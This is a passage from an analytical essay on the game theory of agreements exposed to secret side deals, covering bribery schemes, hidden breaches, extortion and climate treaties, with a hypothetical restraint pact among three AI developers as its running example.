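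A Nash equilibrium is negotiation-proof if no group can raise an objection that ends in another negotiation-proof equilibrium that all its members prefer. Without nestedness, Xue can't build this definition up from single players, and instead looks for a consistent set of possible negotiations. A set is consistent if no group has reason to abandon one negotiation in the set for another in the set, and if, for every negotiation outside it, some group has reason to abandon that negotiation for one inside.

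The pact among the three developers isn't negotiation-proof. A and D announce that A will train at D, and B responds by joining them. Each of them prefers the final agreement to the plan it objected to. Leaving random choices aside, the only negotiation-proof agreement is for A and B to train at D.

Foresight can also sustain an agreement that is not coalition-proof. In one of Xue's games, three players start with payoffs of 2, 2 and 1. The first two can move together to an outcome that gives them 3 each and the third player nothing. Neither would then go back, so the move is credible under coalition-proofness. But the third player would respond with a move that leaves the first with only 1. The first player foresees this and refuses to take part.

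Even a strong Nash equilibrium can fail this test. In another game, each player starts with 2, and the first two can make a joint move that leaves their own payoffs at 2 and reduces the third player's to 0. The third player can then get 1 by changing strategy, which gives the others 3 and 4. The joint move gains the first two nothing directly, and they make it only to get the third player to change strategy. Xue then changes the game so that the first player can take 4 before the third responds, leaving the second with 0. The second player now refuses to make the joint move, so the original agreement holds.

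Some games have no negotiation-proof equilibrium. Xue offers a weaker version that always exists in finite games, though it may leave several agreements standing.

The main problem with applying negotiation-proofness to secret deals is that Xue's players negotiate openly, so they can agree on every step before anyone takes a risk. Secret partners may have to take the risk first. Suppose D got 6 instead of 4 from copying A's model. The pact would still not be negotiation-proof, because nobody trains anything until the talks are over, and by then B has joined and D can't copy safely. But if A acted secretly while B was still undecided, D would copy the model and get 6. A would expect this and stay in the pact.

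Chwe's *Farsighted Coalitional Stability* also assumes that groups act publicly. Groups form freely, can't sign binding contracts, and consider that another group may react to their move, a third to that reaction, and so on without limit. In Chwe's solution, the largest consistent set, a group judges a departure by the worst stable outcome that might follow, whereas Xue's groups judge it by the best.

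A and D would leave the pact even on this cautious view. After A moves to D, the only stable outcome is the one in which B joins. D might copy the model, but that outcome wouldn't be stable because A would see the copying and withdraw.

That reasoning works only if A sees the copying in time to withdraw. Assuming that moves are public can also make cooperation look safer than it is. Suzuki and Muto (2000), in *Farsighted Stability in Prisoner's Dilemma*, find that both mutual cooperation and mutual defection pass Chwe's test, even when the two players act independently and don't choose at random. Yet each player could gain by defecting from mutual cooperation if the other noticed too late to respond. Xue notes that Chwe's set can include agreements that aren't Nash equilibria, and that in related theories such agreements need either binding contracts or departures that everyone can see.

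Neither hoping for the best nor fearing the worst describes very well how a group would predict the next group's move. *Equilibrium coalitional behavior* (Kimya, 2020) instead requires each group in a chain to choose the best of all its options.

The most useful of these ideas for a pact that must survive secret deals is probably the simplest one, that a party leaving the pact may recruit again. An analyst can check for such chains of deals by asking who would be worse off after a first side deal and what that party would then accept. The formal concepts are less reliable because each assumes either contracts or publicity that secret partners may not have.

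### Buying every vote for a few cents

So far the non-member has needed a partner who gains from the side deal. But a non-member who can make believable promises may be able to break a pact and leave every member worse off, while paying them almost nothing.

Dal Bó (2004), in *Bribing Voters*, gives the example of three neighbours who own a green space. A property developer wants to buy it cheaply and cover it with houses. The sale goes through if at least two of the neighbours vote for it, and each neighbour would then be, say, $100 worse off. Without bribes, we would expect them to vote no.

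The property developer privately offers each neighbour one cent for a yes vote, plus $100 if that vote is decisive. A yes vote is decisive if exactly one other neighbour also votes yes. Each neighbour then faces these payoffs.

| Other neighbours who vote yes | Payoff from voting no | Payoff from voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 cent |
| One | 0 | 1 cent |
| Two | –$100 | –$99.99 |

If neither or both of the others vote yes, this neighbour's vote doesn't change the outcome, and voting yes earns one cent. If exactly one of the others votes yes, this neighbour's yes costs $100 but earns $100.01. Voting yes is better by one cent in every case, so all three vote yes. No single vote is then decisive, so the property developer pays only three cents in total for a decision that costs the neighbours $300.

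The scheme works for a committee of any size and any majority rule short of unanimity. Under unanimity, every yes vote is decisive, so the property developer would have to pay all three members in full. The scheme would work even if the houses were worth only a dollar to the developer, whereas if one person owned the green space, the price would be at least $100.

The same scheme can work against a pact that holds no votes. Suppose D needs chips from two of the three members to build a banned model, and each member loses 100 if D succeeds. Supplying chips is like voting yes. D can promise each member a small sum for its chips, plus 100 if exactly one other member supplies them.

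Members also lose something by supplying the chips. Dal Bó allows for a similar loss, which a voter bears for voting yes whatever the result, such as a guilty conscience or angry constituents. If each member loses 20 by supplying chips, D can pay each of them slightly more than 20 and promise the extra 100 for a decisive delivery. D pays about 60 in total, compared with 240 for buying two members outright at 120 each. The members' combined loss from the model is still 300, and D's payments cover none of it.

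Once D has made its offers, the members are in a prisoner's dilemma, so accepting is coalition-proof and a joint promise to refuse isn't credible. Here, coalition-proofness gives a badly wrong answer unless the analyst includes D's offers in the game.

### What the buyer needs

The members don't have to promise anything, but they have to believe D's promise to pay the 100, although D never has to pay it if the scheme works. Without that promise, a neighbour who expected exactly one other yes vote would vote no, and the sale could fail. Dal Bó assumes that the buyer can commit itself and suggests that a long-lived company might do so by building a reputation for keeping its word.

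Secrecy makes such a reputation harder to build. Members can't easily find out whether D paid the people it bribed before, and anyone D cheated can't complain without admitting their own breach.

D also has to tie its payments to what every member did. In Dal Bó's example, if the ballot is secret, the property developer can pay only according to the result. It then has to spend slightly more than $200, enough to compensate two neighbours in full. The developer has to spend the same amount if the votes are public but each neighbour's payment can depend only on their own vote.

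A secret ballot therefore protects the neighbours well. It does less to protect a pact that members breach by delivering to the buyer, because D can count the shipments. The members can't count them, so a member whose delivery was decisive has to trust D not to claim falsely that all three members supplied chips. Secrecy again weakens the large promise, this time because the member owed the money can't tell that it is due.

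Open voting can also help the members. Constituents who see each vote can punish a member who sells one, which raises the price of a vote. Dal Bó finds that a secret ballot makes bribery more expensive unless the personal harm from being seen to vote yes is at least twice the harm from the decision. In the example, a neighbour would have to mind the disgrace at least as much as losing $200 for this exception to apply.

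Finally, D's scheme works only if the members can't organise a refusal. To do so, they would need repeated dealings or a contract that fines anyone who accepts D's offer, because talking among themselves isn't enough. With large enough fines, they could make the scheme as expensive for D as they liked, but they would need the money to pay the fines and some way to collect them. Members of a pact with no outside enforcer may have neither.

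Dal Bó also considers letting the neighbours vote secretly, before the main vote, on whether to require unanimity. This rules out the three-cent bribe. If all three have to approve the change, the property developer can still block it by compensating one of them in full. If any one of them can impose it, the developer has to compensate all three.

Secrecy helps the buyer here because members can't fine someone for a delivery they never discover, and they have little reason to prepare a joint defence against offers they don't know about.

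Dal Bó's scheme works even when the offers are secret, because each member should accept no matter what the others have been promised. With simpler bribes, secrecy can be expensive. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019) studies a buyer who pays a fixed amount for each yes vote and wants to be certain of winning. Three members again decide by majority. Each privately knows how much the proposal would hurt them, an amount equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If there are several voting equilibria, the members settle on the one they like best.

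Suppose the buyer publicly offers all three the same bribe b, and the members accept only if their loss is below some cutoff v. A member's vote is decisive if exactly one of the other two accepts, which happens with probability 2v(1 − v). Someone whose loss is exactly v should be indifferent between the bribe and the expected harm, so

b = v × 2v(1 − v).

The right-hand side is largest when v is 2/3, where it equals 8/27. If the bribe is larger than 8/27, no cutoff below 1 satisfies the equation, and everyone accepts. The buyer can therefore guarantee a win by paying slightly more than 8/9 in total.

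If the offers are private, the price rises to 2. Each member suspects that the buyer has bribed only two people, the minimum needed, which would make each bribed vote decisive. The buyer therefore has to pay each bribed member 1, the most that member might lose. The public offer is cheaper because it convinces each member that the others will probably accept, so a single refusal would change nothing.

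A patient buyer might not have to approach everyone at once. Louis-Sidois and Musolff describe a 2006 model by Genicot and Ray in which the buyer makes offers one after another, even to people who can coordinate their responses. Holding out becomes less valuable as more people sign. People accept less than holding out is currently worth because they expect the others to give in eventually. The buyer generally pays early signers a lot and recovers the money by signing up the rest very cheaply.

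## Hidden breaches and private information

When some members of a pact secretly break it, the others may still notice signs, such as lost customers or a rise in data centres' electricity use. But these can also occur when everyone has kept the pact.

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, treated hidden breaches as the central difficulty of policing a cartel. A firm that gives secret discounts takes sales from the other firms, which see their sales fall but can't tell why. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares them to a dice player who suspects that the die is unfair. Suppose the player expects to lose 15 rounds in 50. Losing 20 proves little, because a fair die would give a result at least that bad about one time in twelve. Losing 400 in 1,000 is the same rate, but a fair die would practically never produce it. The player can eventually be sure of the cheating,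 but only after losing many rounds.

### Punishing when nobody has cheated

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, asked how a cartel could work when firms can't see one another's output. The firms see only the market price, which depends on total output and on random changes in demand. They agree to restrict output as long as the price stays above a certain level, the trigger price. If it falls below that level, they all return to their non-cartel output for a fixed time, then restrict output again.

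A firm that secretly produces more earns more today but makes a price war more likely. With a suitable trigger price and a long enough price war, no firm cheats. Price wars still happen whenever demand is weak. Each firm can work out that the others had no reason to cheat, so it knows that weak demand caused the low price. It still joins the price war, because cheating would be profitable if firms ignored low prices.

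In one of Green and Porter's examples, the price has a 2.5% chance each week of setting off a ten-week price war, so the cartel has about one a year even if no member cheats. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. Price wars hold the cartel together in this model, although economists had usually taken them as a sign that a cartel was breaking down.

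The three developers face a similar trade-off between false alarms and deterrence. Suppose they choose every month whether to restrain themselves or race, and δ is 0.95. As before, each gets 6 if all restrain themselves and 3 if all race, and if two race together, those two get 8 each. These payoffs are now averages, and monthly results vary too much to show whether anyone raced. The only evidence is a monthly estimate of the industry's electricity use. If the estimate exceeds an agreed level, all three race for a fixed number of months and then return to restraint.

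A and B are considering racing together for a month, which would bring each an extra 2. The table compares four alarm levels. The last column shows each company's average monthly payoff when nobody cheats, with later months discounted.

| Chance of a false alarm | Chance of an alarm if A and B race | Shortest punishment that deters them | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 2 months | 5.19 |
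| 5% | 50% | 2 months | 5.75 |
| 1% | 20% | 5 months | 5.88 |
| 0.1% | 2% | None is long enough | – |

The most sensitive alarm catches the pair four times in five, but it goes off by mistake about once every five months, and the punishments destroy much of the pact's value. The third alarm misses most breaches but is the best of the four. With a punishment of five months, an alarm costs each company about 13 in present value. Racing raises the chance of an alarm by 19 percentage points, so A and B each expect to lose 0.95 × 0.19 × 13, or about 2.3, which is more than the 2 they would gain. With the last alarm, even the threat of racing forever after an alarm wouldn't deter A and B.

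Members can also lose less to false alarms by making a less ambitious agreement. Green and Porter cite Porter's result that the best cartel of this kind gives up some profit in normal times, because fewer and shorter price wars are enough to deter firms that have less to gain from cheating.

Green and Porter check only whether a firm would cheat alone. In their market, though, two firms have no reason to overproduce together, because each one's extra output hurts the other. Joint cheating is a greater danger among the developers, because a second developer who races helps the first.

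A joint decision to forgive is harder to rule out. Once the alarm goes off, the three developers would each save about 13 if they all ignored it. Green and Porter answer that cheating would be profitable if firms ignored low prices. That is a good reason not to forgive routinely, but it doesn't stop the members from agreeing to forgive once. And since Green and Porter think that firms would probably need an explicit agreement to set up the scheme, the same firms could presumably talk again after the price fell. Although a firm gains nothing by stopping a price war on its own, the firms would all gain by agreeing to stop.

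### Paying for one another's losses

Price wars are wasteful because they punish everyone at once. Chan and Zhang (2016), in *Approximate efficiency in repeated games with side-payments and correlated signals*, show that members can avoid nearly all of this waste if they can talk and pay one another. In their model, nobody sees what the others do, and each player receives a private signal that the others can't see. The players' total payoff can still come as close as they like to the best possible total, under these conditions:

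- Each player can observe its own payoff.
- Any player who departs alone from the best outcome lowers the total payoff of the group.
- Players can send public messages and make side payments that everyone sees.
- No player's signal ever rules out any signal that another player might have received.
- Players are sufficiently patient.

Earlier results generally required every breach to be statistically detectable from the other players' signals. Chan and Zhang instead use the harm a breach does to the other players' payoffs.

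The players keep to the best outcome for a long block of T periods and then report what they received. If a player's total is below a target, each of the others bears a penalty equal to the shortfall, so anyone considering a breach has to count the harm to others as a personal loss. The penalty combines a side payment with a small chance that cooperation ends for good.

The target is slightly above what a player would normally receive, by T^(2/3), where T is the number of periods in a block, so the players usually bear a small penalty even when nobody has cheated. With a block of 1,000 periods, the margin is 100, or 0.1 per period. With a million periods, it is 10,000, or 0.01 per period. As in the dice game, luck matters less over a longer run. But a thousand months is more than 80 years, so the result shows what is possible in principle, not how well a group of companies could do in the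 next ten years.

Chan and Zhang also have to deal with players who learn too much during play. If A's own signals suggest that B is already well above its target, A would lose nothing by harming B a little. Their solution is a kind of side bet that pays A a bonus in just those cases, so that A still cares about B's payoff. B is always almost certain that it won't have to pay, so the bet doesn't tempt B to cheat.

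The theorem doesn't cover joint deviations, because Chan and Zhang's equilibrium requires only that no player gains by deviating alone. Their scheme still offers some protection against deviations by pairs. If A and B race together throughout a block, C gets 1 per period instead of 6. A and B would each have to bear C's shortfall of 5, leaving each with 3 instead of 6, so they wouldn't gain from the breach as long as C reported its loss.

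But in the simplest version of the scheme, where the players' signals are independent, C gains nothing by reporting it, because C's report affects only the penalties of A and B. By the end of the block, C has already suffered the loss, and A and B could secretly pay it to report that all went well. A and B together gained 4 per period by racing, so they still profit if C accepts less than that. The full version of the scheme rewards honest reports, but the reward shrinks towards zero as the block gets longer.

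Chan and Zhang's model leaves out such bribes because all side payments in it are public. This omission is serious. Ali and Liu prove that in a repeated game, members who can pay one another secretly must together get at least what they could secure by acting as a single player. Whoever gains from a joint breach can compensate the other partners, and nobody else can respond to a payment they don't see.

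### False accusations

C could also threaten A with a bad report. If a bad report would cost A money, C can demand payment for a good one even when A has done nothing wrong.

*The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* (Barron and Guo, 2020) studies this kind of extortion. For example, a company might hire a series of contractors, each for one job. Each contractor chooses an effort between 0 and 1, which is worth the same amount to the company and costs the contractor half its square, so full effort is worth 1 and costs 1/2. The contractors can't see one another's jobs, but they read one another's public reports. If a contractor reports that the company didn't pay, later contractors refuse to work for it.

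If contractors make no threats and δ is at least 1/2, they all make full effort and the company pays each of them 1/2, because it would rather pay than lose all its future contractors.

Now suppose a contractor does nothing and threatens to report the company unless it pays 0.49. The company was willing to pay 0.50 to avoid a bad report, so it pays. The contractor avoids the effort of working and gives up only 0.01. Every contractor can do the same, so none works. The company then has no useful relationships left to protect and stops paying. Barron and Guo prove that every equilibrium of this game has no effort and no pay.

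The same thing could happen in a pact that punishes members on the word of other members. C could neglect its obligations and threaten to accuse A if A complained. A would keep quiet, and perhaps pay C too. This arrangement is itself a secret side deal, and the pact's system of punishment makes it possible.

Barron and Guo assume that contractors always carry out their threats, even though a contractor who has finished a job has little reason to care what happens next. They get similar results if the company and the contractor instead bargain over what the report will say. They don't expect everyone to make such threats, and contractors who strictly prefer telling the truth would not. But they cite real cases, including an investigation of Airbnb that found a network of hosts who changed guests' accommodation at the last minute and then wrote scathing reviews of those who complained.

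The remedy is to make a threat more powerful when the person making it has done the work. Suppose an investigation confirms the contractor's work with a probability equal to the contractor's effort, and others act on the contractor's complaint only if the work is confirmed. The contractor now has a reason to work, because a threat to complain has no force without effort. If δ is at least 2/3, the company does best with an effort of 1/2, for which it pays 1/4 on average. This is only half the effort it would get without extortion, and the contractor keeps a profit of 1/8.

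Investigating whether the company paid usually doesn't help, because it doesn't show whether the contractor deserved the money. So a pact that relies on accusations or rewards informants should check whether the accuser or informant has kept its own obligations.

A continuing relationship between the two parties can also help support effort. Suppose each gains 2 from getting on well afterwards. They can use the relationship to punish a contractor who shirks, punish a company that doesn't pay for good work, and reward a company that refuses to pay a shirker. Together, these can support effort that costs up to 6, three times the value of the relationship. Rewarding the company for refusing is useful only because of extortion, since a contractor who shirked wouldn't otherwise demand payment.

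Barron and Guo also consider contractors who are reluctant to make threats, so that only some do. The company then usually does better with milder punishments than it would choose if nobody made threats. Harsher punishments get more work out of honest contractors, but they also encourage extortion and increase the amount contractors can demand for staying silent.

### Offers that others cannot see

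Even a party that has kept its word can lose if it doesn't know what the others have agreed. Suppose D, a chip maker, wants to limit the number of chips it sells to A and B, who compete for the same customers. If we count in thousands, each chip earns its user 12 minus the total number sold, and costs D nothing to make. D earns the most by selling 6 in all, 3 to A and 3 to B. It charges each buyer 18 and earns 36.

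Once A has signed, D has a reason to sell more to B. If B gets 4.5 chips instead of 3, each chip earns 4.5. B's chips are then worth 20.25, so D can charge B more than 18. But A paid 18 for chips that are now worth only 13.5. If A expects this, it won't pay 18.

What A will pay depends on what it believes about B's contract. Suppose A expects B to get the usual offer whatever D offers A, and B expects the same about A. D then sells each of them 4 chips for 16. It earns only 32, and 8 chips are in use instead of 6. The problem gets worse with more buyers, and with ten D would earn only about 12.

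A and B might instead each assume that the other always gets the same offer. If D then offers A 4.5 chips, A concludes that B is getting 4.5 too, so A will pay only 13.5. D therefore has no reason to exceed the limit, and it sells 3 chips to each and earns 36 after all.

Hart and Tirole (1990), in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure*, analysed a supplier with this problem. McAfee and Schwartz (1994), in *Opportunism in Multilateral Vertical Contracting*, compared the two beliefs above with a third, held by "wary" buyers, who ask what D would most like to offer the others, given the offer they have just received. It is hard to say which belief is right, because buyers need one only when D makes an offer they didn't expect, which doesn't happen in equilibrium.

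Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* (1999) covers a wider range of deals between one party and many others. When the offers are public, the waste comes from the deals' effect on anyone who refuses to sign. When the offers are private, it comes from the signatories' effect on one another at the best outcome, such as A's loss when B gets more chips.

Secrecy hurt D here, just as it raised the cost of bribes in Louis-Sidois and Musolff's model. Suspicion protected the voters in that model, but here it makes buyers pay less for their chips, and D sells more of them. If the pact is meant to limit the number of chips, secrecy defeats it, even though only the final customers gain from the extra sales.

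### Partners who hide their costs

Private information can also hinder side deals. Suppose A would gain 6 if B joined it in a breach. B would lose between 0 and 10, with every amount equally likely, and only B knows how much. A makes B a single offer.

If A offers p, B accepts if its loss is below p, which happens with probability p/10. A's expected gain is therefore

(6 − p) × p/10,

which is largest when p is 3. B accepts this offer 30% of the time. Yet a price that suited both of them would exist whenever B's loss was below 6, which is 60% of the time. Half of the profitable breaches don't happen, because A would rather risk a refusal than pay too much.

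A could ask B how much B would lose from the breach, but B would exaggerate. B may also doubt what A says about its own gain, for example if A is hiding how capable its models are. Partners who deal with each other for years may learn more, but B then has another reason to refuse low offers, since refusing makes its losses look larger.

*Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (Laffont and Martimort, 1997) models collusion between partners who can sign an enforceable side contract but don't know each other's private information. The contract has to give each partner a reason to reveal what they know. This limits what they can achieve together, even though they can enforce their agreement, which most secret partners can't.

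Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, found that someone who designs the rules for a group can often do as well as if its members couldn't collude. Roughly speaking, the designer makes the group bear the full consequences of its joint choices, so the members can't gain as a group by coordinating what they say. This requires a designer who can collect payments and stick to the rules. A pact with no outside enforcer has no such designer, so its members can count on mistrust between partners in a side deal, but probably can't use Che and Kim's remedy.

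### Promises to non-members

Members might try to keep D from making side deals by promising it rewards for good behaviour. In *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts*, a preliminary paper on the programme of the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting, Miller and Watson (2025) find that members can't credibly promise a non-member such as D any reward, or threaten it with any punishment, that extends past the next time they renegotiate.

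In their model, members can renegotiate in each period how everyone will behave from then on, and non-members cannot take part. Suppose the members have promised to reward D, a non-member, for restraint. When they next meet, D has already shown restraint, and they would rather keep the money. If they had planned to punish D, they would drop the punishment for a plan that served them better. D therefore has the same prospects at the start of every new agreement, whatever it did before.

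Members can still motivate one another over the long run, because the others can reduce any member's share in the agreement without making the group as a whole worse off. They can also pay D for good behaviour before they next meet. A member that fails to pay its part gets a smaller share later, so D can trust the members to pay.

The value of a promised reward falls sharply as renegotiation becomes more likely. Suppose members promise to pay D 1 a month from next month for as long as it behaves, and δ is 0.95. If they never renegotiate, the promise is worth 19 today. With a 10% chance of renegotiation each month, it is worth about 5.9, and with a 50% chance only about 0.9.

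Miller and Watson apply the model to climate agreements in which members renegotiate every period. In their simplest example, two of three identical countries are members. Each country gains 1 from every unit of emissions that any country cuts, and cutting *a* units costs *a*². A country on its own would cut 0.5 units. If δ is at least 0.75, the two members cut 1 unit each and pay the non-member to cut 1.5. The members choose their own cuts based only on their own gains, because they can't charge the non-member for what it gains. When they pay the non-member to cut more, its own gain covers part of the cost.

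Miller and Watson also say that members end up better off than non-members. In this example, that is true only if δ is below about 0.57. When δ is 0.75 or more, the non-member gets 2.25 after payment and each member gets 2, so a country would prefer to be the non-member.

Everyone in this model sees everything, so secrecy doesn't cause the limit on promises, but it can make the problem worse. Suppose D could gain 10 from a side deal, and the members pay it 2 a month not to make one. With a 10% monthly chance of renegotiation, losing these payments would cost D about 11.8, which is enough to deter it if the members are sure to find out at once. If they have only a one-in-five chance of finding out, D expects to lose about 2.4 and makes the deal.

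## Environmental treaties as an application of the theory

Game theorists have applied these ideas to climate and pollution treaties more thoroughly than to almost any other kind of agreement. No world government can force a state to join such a treaty or stay in it, and a country that stays out still benefits from the members' emission cuts. Economists have rough estimates of what each region would pay to cut emissions and what it would gain, so they can calculate which regions would join and which would leave. Most of this work concerns countries that openly stay out, though members can also cheat in secret.

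### Internal and external stability

A treaty is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving on its own, and externally stable if no non-member would gain by joining on its own. D'Aspremont and co-authors proposed the two conditions in 1983 to study price-fixing cartels, according to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026).

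If all countries are alike, let m(k) be the payoff of each member of a treaty with k members, and o(k) the payoff of each non-member. The treaty is stable if

m(k) ≥ o(k − 1) and o(k) ≥ m(k + 1).

Finus (2008) explains in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* that a stable treaty is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each country chooses whether to sign. In the standard version, the members choose the emissions that are best for them as a group, while each non-member chooses the emissions that are best for itself. If a member leaves, the remaining members switch to the emissions that are now best for their group, and the leaver faces no other penalty.

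Carraro and Siniscalco's *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (1993) and Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) set the early direction of this research. Grabisch and colleagues summarise the result as a treaty of typically two or three countries, unless something else encourages countries to join. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis later showed that in a common version of the model, with quadratic benefits and costs, at most four countries join, however many there are. Barrett concluded that when many countries share a resource, a self-enforcing treaty can improve little on no cooperation.

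### Ten countries

Suppose ten identical countries each choose whether to abate (cut their emissions). Abating costs a country 2.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. A country on its own won't abate, because it would lose 1.5. Two treaty members won't either, because if both abated, each would gain 2 at a cost of 2.5. With three or more members, abating is worthwhile for the group.

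| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each non-member | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 6 | 5 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 | 8 |
| 10 | 7.5 | – | 9 |

A treaty of three is stable. A member that leaves gets nothing, because the other two stop abating, and a non-member that joins gets 1.5 instead of 3. No larger treaty is stable, because a member that leaves saves 2.5 and loses only 1.

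The ten countries together gain 22.5 from the three-member treaty, which is 30% of the 75 they would gain if all of them abated. With a hundred countries, the stable treaty would still have three members and would achieve only 3% of the possible gain.

Large treaties can be stable when there is less to gain from them. If abating cost 8.5, nine countries would sign, because if one left, the other eight would stop abating. But even full cooperation would then be worth only 15 in total. Large treaties can also be stable when countries differ, but in a model by Pavlova and de Zeeuw that Grabisch and colleagues describe, they depend on members that contribute little to reducing the damage. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) let countries differ in how much they suffer from pollution and find that this doesn't make stable treaties any larger.

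### Countries that join together

Having no treaty is also a Nash equilibrium in the example, because one country signing alone changes nothing. But if three countries sign together, each gets 0.5 instead of nothing, and none of them would then leave. Coalition-proofness therefore rules out the equilibrium with no treaty.

A larger treaty wouldn't last even if several countries joined at once. Suppose three of the seven non-members join the treaty of three at the same time. Each newcomer gets 3.5 instead of 3, and the original members go from 0.5 to 3.5. But any newcomer could then get 5 by leaving, so the joint move isn't credible. If all seven joined, each country would get 7.5 but could get 9 by leaving. The treaty of three is therefore coalition-proof, although it isn't a strong Nash equilibrium.

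Shinohara (2010), in *Coalition-proof Equilibria in a Voluntary Participation Game*, proves a general result and names the ratification of environmental treaties as an important application. He assumes that if a country would not gain by joining one group, it would not gain by joining a group that does more either. Under this assumption, a Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof exactly when no other Nash equilibrium makes every country better off.

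The reason is much the same as for the neighbours paying towards a flood wall. A joint move benefits everyone in the group only if total abatement rises. That requires another country to join the treaty, and that country will then want to leave.

In emissions treaties, the requirement that joint moves be credible mostly blocks helpful expansions, because countries have little reason to breach in groups. A country that leaves the full treaty alone gets 9, while two that leave together get only 8 each, since each suffers from the other's emissions. The three AI developers were in the opposite position, because a developer that raced got a higher payoff if a second one raced too. Modeling only lone departures may therefore be adequate for emissions treaties but leave out the main danger in a pact on AI.

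Countries negotiate how much of a public good to provide and how to share the cost, as well as how many members an agreement will have. *Contributing or free-riding?* models these decisions as a game in which players first decide whether to take part and then offer payments towards the good. The stable outcomes are the game's perfectly coalition-proof equilibria. At least one always exists, unlike in the vote on how to split a dollar, but it is usually inefficient. Furusawa and Konishi (2011), in *Free-Riding-Proof International Environmental Agreements*, find that a coalition that withstands free-riding can include only a few countries.

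### Paying countries to join

Non-members might pay another country to join in their place. Suppose two of them each offer another non-member 0.8 to join the three-member treaty. The new member would get 1.5 from membership plus 1.6 in payments, for a total of 3.1 instead of 3. The two payers would each get 4 − 0.8 = 3.2, also up from 3. The original members would gain as well.

But the deal fails for the same reason as developer A's side payment to developer B, even though this one would have helped everyone. If the third country gets the money first, it can leave again and end up with 4.6, while the payers have 2.2 each. A promise to pay it afterwards isn't credible either.

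Sharing the gains differently within the treaty doesn't solve the problem either. The members of a four-member treaty earn 6 in total, but each could get 3 by leaving, so keeping them all would take 12.

Carraro and Siniscalco found that members can enlarge a treaty by using their own money to pay other countries to join, but that this requires some form of commitment. In the example, suppose the three original members can commit to staying, abating and paying others to abate. Each of the other seven countries would save 1.5 by not abating, so the three offer each of them slightly more than that, at a cost of about 3.5 per original member. Each original member ends up with about 4, compared with 0.5 before, and each recruit gets about 9.

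Everyone gains, but the three committed countries gain least, so each would rather be one of the seven. The three would also have to check that the recruits had abated before paying them. Carraro (1998), in *The Structure of International Environmental Agreements*, still considered a treaty signed by every country quite unlikely, even if countries used transfers and negotiated several issues at once.

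Transfers do more to hold a treaty together when countries differ. Finus reports results from STACO, a climate model with 12 world regions, in which China can cut emissions cheaply but gains little from doing so, while the European Union gains a lot but its cuts are expensive. If a treaty required cuts wherever they were cheapest, China would make most of them for little benefit, so it would leave without transfers.

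The table gives the best stable result under several rules. The last column compares each result's gain in world welfare with the gain from full cooperation.

| Rules | Best stable result | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may join, no transfers | No treaty | 0% |
| A majority of members must accept newcomers, no transfers | Former Soviet Union, Brazil and "rest of the world" | 4% |
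| All members must accept newcomers, several treaties allowed, no transfers | Three treaties covering seven regions | 12% |
| Anyone may join, members share gains by GDP | European Union and China | 24% |
| Anyone may join, members share gains by current emissions | United States, Eastern Europe, energy exporters and China | 36% |

Four other ways of sharing the gains, which Finus links to ideas of fairness, achieved between about 1% and 13%. He warns against relying on the exact figures, and the data are now about two decades old, so the pattern is more informative. Payments that roughly preserve the existing advantages of rich and high-emitting regions keep more of those regions in the treaty.

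Letting members turn newcomers away also helps keep a treaty stable. A region that benefits a lot and contributes little would like to join, but its entry can drive out the members that contribute most. Finus and Rundshagen (2003), in *How the Rules of Coalition Formation Affect Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, compare six sets of membership rules and find that treaties become more stable as more members must approve the membership. Such rules would make no difference in the ten-country example, because no country outside the treaty wants to join alone.

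### If one departure ended the treaty

Chander and Tulkens (1994) reached a far more optimistic conclusion by changing one assumption. In *The Core of an Economy With Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, they looked for agreements in the core, meaning agreements that no group of countries could improve on by leaving. A departing group's payoff depends on how the remaining countries respond, and the paper assumes that they stop cooperating and each do what is best for themselves. Under this assumption, Chander and Tulkens constructed a plan of emission cuts that lies in the core, which proves that the core is not empty. Economists call this version of the core the gamma-core.

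In the ten-country example, a country that left the full treaty would now get nothing instead of 9, because the other nine would stop abating. If nine countries left together and continued to abate, they would get 6.5 each, and members of a smaller group would get less each. Countries that left would therefore do worse than in the full treaty, where each gets 7.5.

It is much less clear that the remaining nine countries would stop abating, since they get 6.5 each if they continue and nothing if they stop. Barrett later criticised the threat to stop as not credible. Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, reply that the threat is rational for countries that look ahead, because it prevents the departure. They accept that members might tolerate losing an unimportant country, but argue that it would be irrational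 to tolerate losing an important one.

Repeated play gives one way to test this. Suppose the nine stop abating for a year and the leaver then returns. Each of the nine gives up 6.5 that year and gets 7.5 every year afterwards, instead of 6.5 every year. Stopping is worthwhile for them if the discount factor δ is at least 0.87. If the leaver holds out for three years, δ has to be at least 0.95. The leaver has good reason to hold out if it expects the others to give in first, so the threat works best when nobody doubts that they will persist.

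If one country leaves, the other nine might not return to acting alone. Any three of them could form a small treaty that gives each 0.5, and none of the three would then leave. But Chander and Tulkens's conclusion doesn't require a complete collapse in this example. If the treaty shrank to three members, the country that left would get at most 3, compared with 7.5 before. The full treaty fails only if countries expect most of the others to continue without them.

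Finus makes a different criticism, that a theory in which full cooperation is stable can't do much to explain why real environmental cooperation has been so difficult.

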